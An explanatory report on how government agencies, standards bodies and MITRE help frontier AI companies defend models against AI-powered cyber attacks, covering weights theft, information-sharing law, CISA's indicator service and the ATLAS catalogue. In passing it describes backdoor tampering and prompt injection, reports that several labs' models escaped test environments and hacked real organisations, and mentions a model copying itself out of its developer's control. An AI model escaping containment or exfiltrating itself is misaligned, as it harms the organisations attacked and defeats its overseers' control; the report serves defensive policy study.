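# How Government Agencies and Standards Bodies Help AI Companies Defend Frontier Models Against AI-Powered Cyber Operations

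## What AI companies must defend and which public bodies take part

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States, a handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Like any technology firm, these companies have to keep out thieves, spies and saboteurs. Their task is harder than most because foreign governments want their technology and attackers now use AI. An AI-powered cyber operation is an intrusion, theft or sabotage campaign in which AI does a substantial part of the work.

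AI companies depend on governments for some of their defence. Even a company with good security engineers cannot lawfully intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications, arrest anyone, or grant itself immunity when it shares sensitive data to warn a competitor. A loose collection of agencies, standards organisations and government-funded research centres now offers this kind of help, and most of it is voluntary on both sides.

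### What an attacker may want

An AI company's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the parameters "that encode the core capabilities" of the model. Anyone who copies the very large file that holds them can run the model without the developer, as a foreign intelligence service might do in its own data centre. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Many of the model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. RAND grades protection against such theft on five security levels, which range from stopping amateur attackers to stopping the most capable states.

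Research secrets are also worth stealing, and an employee can take them without breaking in. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account. They covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Secrets can also leak through a supplier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company data.

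A company must also defend the computers on which it trains its models and serves them to customers. An intruder there could steal computing time, ruin a training run, or look for a way into the company's other systems. In 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. The company described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

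An attacker may change how a model behaves instead of stealing it. Tampering means interfering with a model's development, for instance to plant a backdoor, a trigger that produces behaviour the attacker has chosen. A tampered model that checks software for a bank might pass dangerous code whenever a certain phrase appears in it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats whether tampering is feasible in practice as an open question, and experts disagree about whether good security will be enough to prevent it. Prompt injection takes less effort and doesn't require a break-in. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or database and waits for a model to read them.

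Last, an attacker may only want to use the model. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, added that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The case shows that the assets are connected, since a leak of fairly routine information at a supplier helped the group reach one of the most capable models in the world.

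### What AI changes for the attacker

AI mostly makes existing attack methods faster and more efficient. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November 2026 that the danger comes from long-tolerated weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit at enormous scale, rather than from newly invented attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

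The evidence is strongest for AI's ability to find flaws. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Attackers also need less skill than before. Criminals can buy ready-made AI hacking tools on underground markets, and Horne has warned that AI reduces the time, skill and resources needed to find an exploitable weakness, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

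Attackers' need for human labour has fallen quickly. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, identified no fully autonomous attacks in the real world. Over the summer, however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their own models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

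It is hard to tell how much more hacking all this has caused. In early November 2026 British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used software written for red-teaming, in which an organisation authorises attacks on itself to find its weaknesses. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Incident reports of this kind cannot cleanly distinguish a rise in attacks from better detection, though it would be surprising if tools this cheap had made no difference.

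For a frontier company, the security of the outside firms and software it relies on is perhaps a bigger worry than its own. Its engineers may do the basics well, but attackers can also look for a way in through its many contractors, data suppliers and software libraries. Trying them all used to take people and time.

### Protecting a model and preventing its misuse

"AI security" can refer to two separate jobs that people often confuse. The first is protecting the model, which means keeping attackers away from the weights, secrets, computers and training process. The second is preventing misuse, which means stopping customers from using the model to attack others. To do this, the company trains the model to refuse certain requests, watches for suspicious accounts, and may offer its strongest models only to organisations it has vetted.

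A company can succeed at protecting its model's weights but fail at preventing misuse, or the reverse. It could guard the weights perfectly and still sell access to a criminal with a good cover story. It could also build a model that refuses every harmful request and then lose the weights to a thief, who removes the refusals. The two jobs are easy to confuse because theft of the weights also defeats most of the misuse controls. The developer can no longer monitor the user or close the account.

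The two can also conflict, because a safeguard against misuse can block a defender. When Hugging Face's staff investigated their intrusion, they first sent the attack logs to commercial frontier models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

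In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, David Kertai and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in the spring of 2026 that Washington had concentrated on the security of AI systems themselves and had done relatively little about attackers who use AI against other targets. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to guard them against unauthorised access, release and theft. The accompanying code of practice expects access controls, encryption, protection against insiders, independent testing and incident response plans, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

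The code also covers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Like the escapes of summer 2026, this doesn't fit neatly into either job, because the model is both the thing to protect and the source of the attack.

### The public bodies and their powers

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data) and protects the US government's national security systems. It is the US agency most likely to learn that a foreign intelligence service is targeting an AI company before the company notices. But it has no general authority over private networks, and it often cannot share what it knows with people who lack a security clearance.

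The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defense agency. It publishes warnings and guidance and helps victims who ask. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw, but for the most part it can only make recommendations to private AI companies.

The FBI handles investigation and can obtain warrants, seize evidence and bring a case to prosecutors. With Google's cooperation, its investigation led to Ding's conviction, but the verdict came more than three and a half years after the first uploads. Prosecution may deter future thefts, but it does not make stolen information secret again.

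The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, works on measurement and writes voluntary security standards. The Biden administration set up its centre for testing frontier models as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on the security of commercial systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that some have yet to do so. Following the order, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's website still uses both abbreviations, and CAISI remains the more convenient one to use for all dates.

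CAISI is the companies' main point of contact in the US government for testing and security research, but it has no licensing power. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

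These bodies can pool their resources. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISI jointly issued nonbinding advice to AI companies on how to contain models during tests, with technical barriers, human oversight, outside auditors and rules for when to shut a test down. Johnson judged it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

In Britain, the NCSC does much of the work that the NSA and CISA divide between them, as it is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It helps victims of serious incidents and publishes forecasts, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body that tests frontier models but, like the NCSC, does not regulate AI companies. It also works with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, for instance to harden systems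 before an attack, as in UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work more slowly. ETSI's members include companies, while ISO's are national standards bodies. At both, experts negotiate a text that members can accept. The resulting standard isn't binding by itself, but it starts to matter when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it.

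### Why companies talk to MITRE

MITRE is an American non-profit, not a government agency or a formal standards body. It runs federally funded research and development centres, which government agencies sponsor to do long-term technical work that their own staff cannot easily do, so most of its money comes from the federal government. In December 2025, for example, NIST committed $20 million to two new centres with MITRE, one for AI in manufacturing and one for defending critical infrastructure against cyber threats.

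A company that has suffered an embarrassing break-in has reasons to tell MITRE, rather than a regulator, how the intruder got in. MITRE cannot fine the company, revoke its licence or prosecute it. It is also not a rival, because federal procurement rules expect the operator of a federally funded research centre to stay free of conflicts of interest and not to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. However, the government still funds MITRE, and a promise of confidentiality may not survive a court order. Even with these limits, MITRE has used its position between government and industry to build ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

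### The kinds of help

Public bodies and their partners can offer an AI company roughly eight things, and no single body offers them all:

- intelligence about who is attacking and how, chiefly from the NSA, the FBI and the NCSC
- testing of models and their safeguards by CAISI and UK AISI, to which Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a classified threshold for cyber ability
- a common language, so that two companies describing the same attack can tell that it is the same, which is MITRE's speciality
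- standards, from NIST, ETSI and ISO
- legal protection, which takes a legislature: the US Congress gave some to firms that exchange threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015
- coordination when one attack touches many companies, a large part of CISA's work
- facilities, such as the classified environments in which CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing
- money, whether in awards like NIST's to MITRE or in the one-time $500 million matching programme that Kertai and Castro want Congress to create for finding and fixing flaws with frontier AI

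## How companies and governments organised joint cyber defence, 1998 to 2025

Officials designed most of the help now offered to AI companies before those companies existed, for banks, power companies and telephone networks. An attacker who gets into one firm will often try the same method on the next, so a victim's account of a break-in may help other firms more than it helps the victim. For nearly thirty years, American and British officials have looked for ways to share these accounts while they are still useful, and to add what their own intelligence services know.

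### Industry centres and secret intelligence

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The directive modelled the centre partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and left the design to industry. Banks opened an ISAC in 1999, and electricity and IT companies soon had their own.

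In a typical ISAC, members pay a fee and send in reports of attacks, often anonymously. The centre's analysts remove anything that would identify the victim, compare the report with what other members have seen, and send everyone an alert. A company may find this easier than telling a government agency, because no regulator has to see the report. But most of an ISAC's information comes from its members, and a group of banks can't watch a foreign intelligence service prepare an attack.

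On 12 January 2010, Google disclosed that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property and that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Three weeks later, Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post that Google was finalising an agreement under which the NSA would help it analyse the attack and Google would not hand over users' searches or emails.

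It is hard to say what Google gained from this. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for records, the NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any relationship with the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. The improvement that outsiders can see came from Google itself, which rebuilt its internal systems so that a computer on the office network no longer got special trust.

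The Pentagon had already tried a more regular exchange with its contractors. From about 2008, it gave classified threat intelligence to defence companies with cleared staff, and they sent back reports of intrusions. But a contractor couldn't load a secret attack signature into an ordinary firewall, because anyone who could read the firewall's settings could then read the signature. In a 2011 pilot, internet providers held the NSA's signatures in secure equipment and screened the contractors' traffic for them. According to a Carnegie Mellon review that Nakashima described in the Washington Post in January 2012, the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data that the companies didn't already have. Those two detections could still have been valuable if they were the most dangerous cases, but the companies evidently already knew much of what the government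 kept secret.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later offered a similar service, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to other critical industries, with a similar result. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators, the technical traces that identify an attack, with a small number of companies. It closed the service that December and shared none in 2024. Agency officials had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their presumed successes justified, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Officials can still give in-person briefings to executives with security clearances, and CISA granted 396 clearances to people in private companies in 2024, up from 256 in 2023.

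The NSA has since moved towards unclassified work. In 2020 it opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center outside the gates of its headquarters. Analysts there use secret reporting to decide what to look for, then discuss the unclassified traces with engineers at partner companies. The centre also gives defence contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to malicious internet domains. Its partners include large cloud and security companies, so one tip can protect all their customers without each firm needing security clearances and secure equipment. The centre has housed the NSA's AI Security Center since 2023.

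### What the 2015 law protects

Company lawyers were another obstacle to sharing warnings with rivals or agencies. They could reasonably worry that customers would sue over their data, that regulators would treat the exchange as collusion, or that a journalist would obtain the warning through a public-records request.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely to settle these worries. It authorises companies to share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting malware. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of an internet address from which someone keeps testing whether a web server has missed an update. An engineering company that has been hacked may also describe the types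 of files the thieves seem to have taken, to warn others that hold similar ones. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could presumably tell its competitors that an intruder had targeted model weights rather than customer records.

To protect privacy, a company may share only information that fits the legal definitions, and only for a cybersecurity purpose. It must first remove any personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat.

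A company that follows these rules gets several protections. The United States Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits against the company for sharing or receiving indicators. This immunity covers warnings sent to other companies or through DHS's own system. A company that goes straight to the NSA or the FBI generally keeps the law's other protections but not this immunity, even though those agencies may know the most about the attacker.

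Competitors may also share information about an attack without antitrust liability, and the shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Internet Security Alliance, a trade association, quotes the federal exemption, which treats indicators given to the government as "voluntarily shared information". Regulators may not use these indicators to bring enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

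These assurances haven't persuaded everyone. Justice Department officials told auditors that some companies still believed sharing might raise antitrust problems, ten years after Congress passed the exemption, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general published. The companies' lawyers may have doubted that the exemption would hold up, or the companies may not have heard of it.

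The law fits AI companies imperfectly because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model huge numbers of unauthorised queries to train another model to copy its abilities, and may do so through ordinary paid accounts. A developer that warned a rival about those accounts might have to argue that the law covered the warning. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would "absolutely" add distillation attacks to them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

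### How one indicator travels

Suppose an AI developer finds malware on an engineer's laptop, and the malware has been contacting a server abroad. The server's address is an indicator. The developer belongs to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that DHS launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. The address might then travel like this:

1. The developer's security staff confirm that the server is hostile, remove unrelated personal information and get approval to release the address.
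2. They write it in STIX, a standard format for threat data, and send it by a matching protocol called TAXII. MITRE developed both for DHS. They could also use a web form or email, or ask an ISAC to submit it.
3. CISA's software looks for personal information. If it finds any, a member of staff reviews the submission.
4. CISA removes the developer's name. It can also attach a score giving its opinion of the indicator, which helps recipients filter out false alarms.
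5. The service sends the address to the servers of participating agencies and companies.
6. A bank that receives it decides whether it is relevant and loads it into a firewall, which blocks any connection to the hostile server.

The automated steps are quick, so most of the delay probably comes from the people at either end. The delay matters because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. The Treasury's security operations centre told the inspectors general that information from CISA reached it several weeks or months after the attackers were active. Some parts of the Defense Department also waited weeks for enough detail to act on. Commerce Department officials said many AIS indicators lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. A private company is unlikely to get better service than these federal agencies.

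If the NSA discovers the same server through foreign intelligence, the address starts out classified. The Commerce and Justice departments had no way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protecting. Agencies can declassify an indicator, but Treasury officials complained that declassified indicators often arrived without any context. A defender who doesn't know who uses an address, or what for, will struggle to rank it among thousands of others.

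Removing personal data seems to do less damage. In a phishing case, a company can normally share the sender's address and the malicious link but not the names of the employees who received the email. This loses some detail, since the names might show that the attacker was targeting the people who run the training computers. The company can replace most of that detail by describing the recipients' jobs. Officials at all seven departments and offices in the joint review said they had received no notices about a failure to remove such data. It is unclear how often the human check delays an urgent warning.

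### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's figures, as the inspector general published them in 2025, show how uneven the service has been:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
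| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general first reported the decline in AIS in September 2024. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Much of the drop in sharing came from one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data to AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The collection reserved for federal agencies shrank from about 9.5 million indicators in 2021 to about 414,000 in 2022.

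The auditors also blamed CISA for not recruiting participants to AIS. It had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the auditors repeatedly tried to interview CISA's senior managers about a cancelled plan to advertise the service, but never got an answer. The agency also could not say what AIS had cost. It had spent $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 on information sharing as a whole, but had no detailed breakdown.

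CISA accepted the inspector general's recommendations to recruit and keep participants and to document the costs. It commissioned an independent evaluation of the service, which it expected to finish by July 2025, and began work on a new strategy. A year later the recruitment recommendation was still open.

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from a single cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. If that company leaves, as the big federal contributor did, the numbers will fall sharply again.

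A count of indicators doesn't show how many attacks the service stopped, which would be more useful to know. An audit covering 2019 and 2020, when the numbers were rising, found the information "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. The private participants who spoke to the auditors in 2025 called AIS useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached replied, none of them federal, and those who replied probably like the service more than those who didn't.

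By then AIS cost about $1 million a month. The inspector general asked CISA to decide whether it was worth keeping. The agency agreed to weigh the costs and benefits by June 2026 and said it had no immediate plans to close the service.

### Why firms take more than they give

In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn published *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, a mathematical model of the arrangements that the 1998 directive had encouraged. They showed that sharing lets a firm reach a given level of security for less money, but that each firm does better still if it uses the others' information and withholds its own.

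In a simplified version of the argument, two firms each want a level of protection that would cost $10 million to reach alone. When the firms share, each also gets protection worth a quarter of whatever the other spends. If both share honestly, each needs to spend only $8 million, since 8 + (0.25 × 8) = 10.

Now suppose one firm keeps receiving but stops sending. The other firm gets nothing back, so it spends the full $10 million. The silent firm gets $2.5 million worth of protection from that spending, so it spends only $7.5 million itself, half a million less than when both firms shared. The other firm has no reason to keep sending once sharing takes staff time or causes embarrassment. If it stops, each firm spends $10 million again.

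Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that firms need some incentive to keep sharing security information. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing brings greater benefits in more competitive industries. That would be encouraging for AI companies, though both results come from theory, not data on real breaches.

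AIS gives companies almost no such incentive. A company can take the feed for free and never contribute. The law also specifies that receiving an indicator gives a company no right to similar information in future. ISACs give their members slightly more incentive to contribute. Anonymity makes reports less risky to send, and in a small group other members may notice who never sends one. But a member can still pay the fee and share nothing.

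Arrangements reduce free-riding most when they make contribution a condition of something the firm wants. Defence contractors' contracts require them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so a firm that fails to report puts its business with the Pentagon at risk. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require some firms, such as security companies and cloud providers, to share indicators. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments, but the Service points out that those reports explain past attacks, while indicators can prevent the next one. I doubt that a law can make firms candid, and a firm forced to share may send only what its lawyers think it must.

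### Joint planning and borrowed staff

By 2021 CISA wanted companies to plan with the government before an attack as well as share data after one. Its director, Jen Easterly, launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) that August at Black Hat, a security conference. Agencies and companies would write "cyber defense operations plans" together (Friedman, 2021, *CISA's new 'collaborative' group draws praise from Solarium Commission members*). Members also talk in shared online channels, where an engineer at a cloud company can ask a government analyst about unusual activity. Membership is voluntary and does not affect federal contracts. CISA describes the JCDC as an operational group and refers national policy questions elsewhere.

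The main official review came in June 2024 from an advisory committee of executives and former officials. By then the JCDC had 321 partner organisations. People who briefed the committee praised the quick, two-way exchange of intelligence around Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the committee also credited the JCDC with substantial help over Log4j, a flaw in a very widely used piece of software. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024) called for three changes:

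- keep daily work focused on live and possible incidents, and away from policy
- publish clear criteria for joining and for staying a member, within 60 days
- build a "smart rolodex" of who is good at what, and test it in exercises at least twice a year

Several members had been blunter, complaining anonymously to Politico of mismanagement, slow action on tips and too few technical experts, according to The Record. The committee relied on briefings and didn't try to measure how many attacks the JCDC had prevented or shortened. CISA's own evidence is not much stronger. Its *JCDC Success Stories* lists as one achievement that hundreds of participants contributed to a paper on secure software design, which is useful but seems very similar to policy work.

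Easterly accepted all three recommendations that October. *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024* (Easterly, 2024) lists steps already taken, including new channels for urgent incidents and a monthly report to partners. CISA was still studying its membership structure, four months after the committee had asked for criteria within 60 days. CISA also planned to test its coordination in an exercise on AI incidents.

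Under Industry 100, which began in 2017, companies lend staff to Britain's NCSC part-time, often for a day a week or less, and keep paying their salaries. The secondees get security clearance and work beside government analysts. They can see classified material in context and tell the analysts which parts a company could use. When they return to their employers, they can't share the classified material, but they know whom to call and what to take seriously.

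Secondment also reduces free-riding, because a company can't take part without contributing someone's time. But it is hard to scale, because a small firm may not be able to spare a good engineer, and a secondee from one AI company would see information that rivals might prefer to keep from that company.

### The legal framework since 2025

In March 2025 DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had mainly served to exempt joint meetings between councils of agencies and councils of companies from the American law on committees that advise the federal government. That law generally requires such committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records, which would discourage participants from discussing, for example, an unfixed weakness in the power grid.

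DHS presented the closure as part of a wider effort to streamline operations. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported that experts feared it would weaken intelligence sharing. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the closure had effectively frozen many meetings between agencies and infrastructure operators. Companies could still call CISA about an incident, but they had lost their usual protected forum for longer discussions of shared weaknesses.

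More than a year later DHS announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CyberScoop reports that it is meant to fill a similar role. Its forums will let officials and companies review current threats, discuss possible vulnerabilities and form recommendations, according to a DHS filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive. AI developers have no critical infrastructure sector of their own, though the government has proposed an AI-ISAC.

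Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. On 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). After another gap of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. This extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains, so it covered companies that had shared information during the gaps, though they couldn't have counted on this at the time.

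A further stopgap keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who will support a long renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul has confused the law with CISA the agency, whose past contacts with those companies angered Paul. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January.

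The lapses have probably done less harm than the industry's warnings suggested. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged companies from starting or doing more. This is one person's impression, though Daniel is well placed to judge. Separately, Daniel said that cuts in staff and money over the same year had led CISA to send out fewer alerts and NIST to begin adding context to only some newly reported software flaws.

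## MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 2020 to 2026

An attacker's methods change more slowly than the server addresses in a government feed. A group that has learned to steal passwords from a computer's memory will probably do the same at its next target, even if it rents a different server. MITRE has catalogued such methods for more than a decade, and since 2020 it has also catalogued attacks on AI systems.

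### ATT&CK as the model

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 because its researchers, who were playing attackers and defenders on part of its network, needed consistent names for what the attackers did once inside. It published the catalogue in 2015. Version 20, from October 2026, lists 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on ordinary business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Smaller collections cover phones and industrial control systems, and the whole catalogue lists 182 hacking groups.

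In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing credentials. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as reading passwords from memory. A mitigation is a countermeasure that makes a technique harder to carry out or less useful.

The catalogue helps produce countermeasures because people with different jobs can use the same labels. An analyst reads a report of a break-in and gives each step its technique number. A red team then tries those techniques on the company's network, and engineers write detection rules for the ones that nobody noticed. The engineers can also look up existing protections. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) cite a published mapping between ATT&CK techniques and the security controls in NIST's main catalogue, which many companies already have to follow for other reasons.

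### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which applied the ATT&CK format to machine learning. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts knew how intruders moved through networks but not how to fool an image classifier, while the academic researchers who studied such attacks seldom asked how an attacker would reach the classifier. The matrix listed network intrusion steps and attacks on models in one table.

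One of the catalogue's early cases concerned a frontier developer. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, two graduate students rebuilt it without breaking into anything, largely from what OpenAI had published about the model.

MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021. Fourteen of its tactics came from ATT&CK, according to MITRE (2021). The two unique to ATLAS cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that someone who can only query a model can carry out very different attacks from someone who holds its weights. To prepare, an attacker might train a stand-in model offline and rehearse the attack on it.

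ATLAS has since grown quickly:

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | none | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| Mid-2026 | 101 | 77 | 35 | 57 |

The September 2025 figures are from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The count of 101 techniques in 16 tactics comes from the data file MITRE (2026) released on 27 May as version 2026.05. The number of sub-techniques, as of August, comes from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, and the numbers of mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council, a training company. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the December totals are probably a little higher.

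ATLAS covers most of the threats that worry frontier developers. It lists distillation attacks under exfiltration through a model's query interface, and planting a backdoor under poisoning training data or manipulating the model. Theft of the weights over a network falls under a broad entry called "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", but defenders would mostly turn to ATT&CK for the break-in that precedes it.

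### What an entry contains

MISP, a free platform for exchanging threat intelligence, distributes a copy of ATLAS that shows how MITRE structures an entry. In the identifier AML.T0008.003, "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning, "T0008" is the parent technique of acquiring infrastructure for an attack, and "003" is the sub-technique. According to the entry's description, attackers may obtain physical objects, such as laser pointers or stickers with patterns that confuse a camera, to disrupt a model or its sensors. The entry also includes a web link and a reference to the parent technique.

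On the ATLAS website, a technique's page also links to its tactic, to relevant mitigations and to case studies in which someone used it. Each case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques. The attack may be a crime or an experiment, because ATLAS accepts what MITRE calls "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups.

Since September 2025, each technique has also carried one of three maturity labels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. MITRE later added a filter to the website so that a team with little time can start with the techniques real attackers have used.

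Starting with the most mature attacks is sensible, but the maturity label measures the evidence for an attack rather than the harm it could do. A prank on a shop's chatbot could count as "realized", while a backdoor in a frontier model might only be "feasible". A frontier developer that worked through the list in order of maturity would address some of its worst risks last.

### Who pays for the Secure AI project

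Much of the recent growth has come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a part of MITRE where member organisations pay for shared research and MITRE publishes the results for everyone. Its Secure AI project, which began in June 2024, had four aims (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024): to expand ATLAS through incident sharing, add case studies on systems that industry uses, describe new mitigations, and keep ATLAS consistent with ATT&CK. Participating companies fund the work, and the Center's project page, *Secure AI v1.0*, lists non-profit participants separately.

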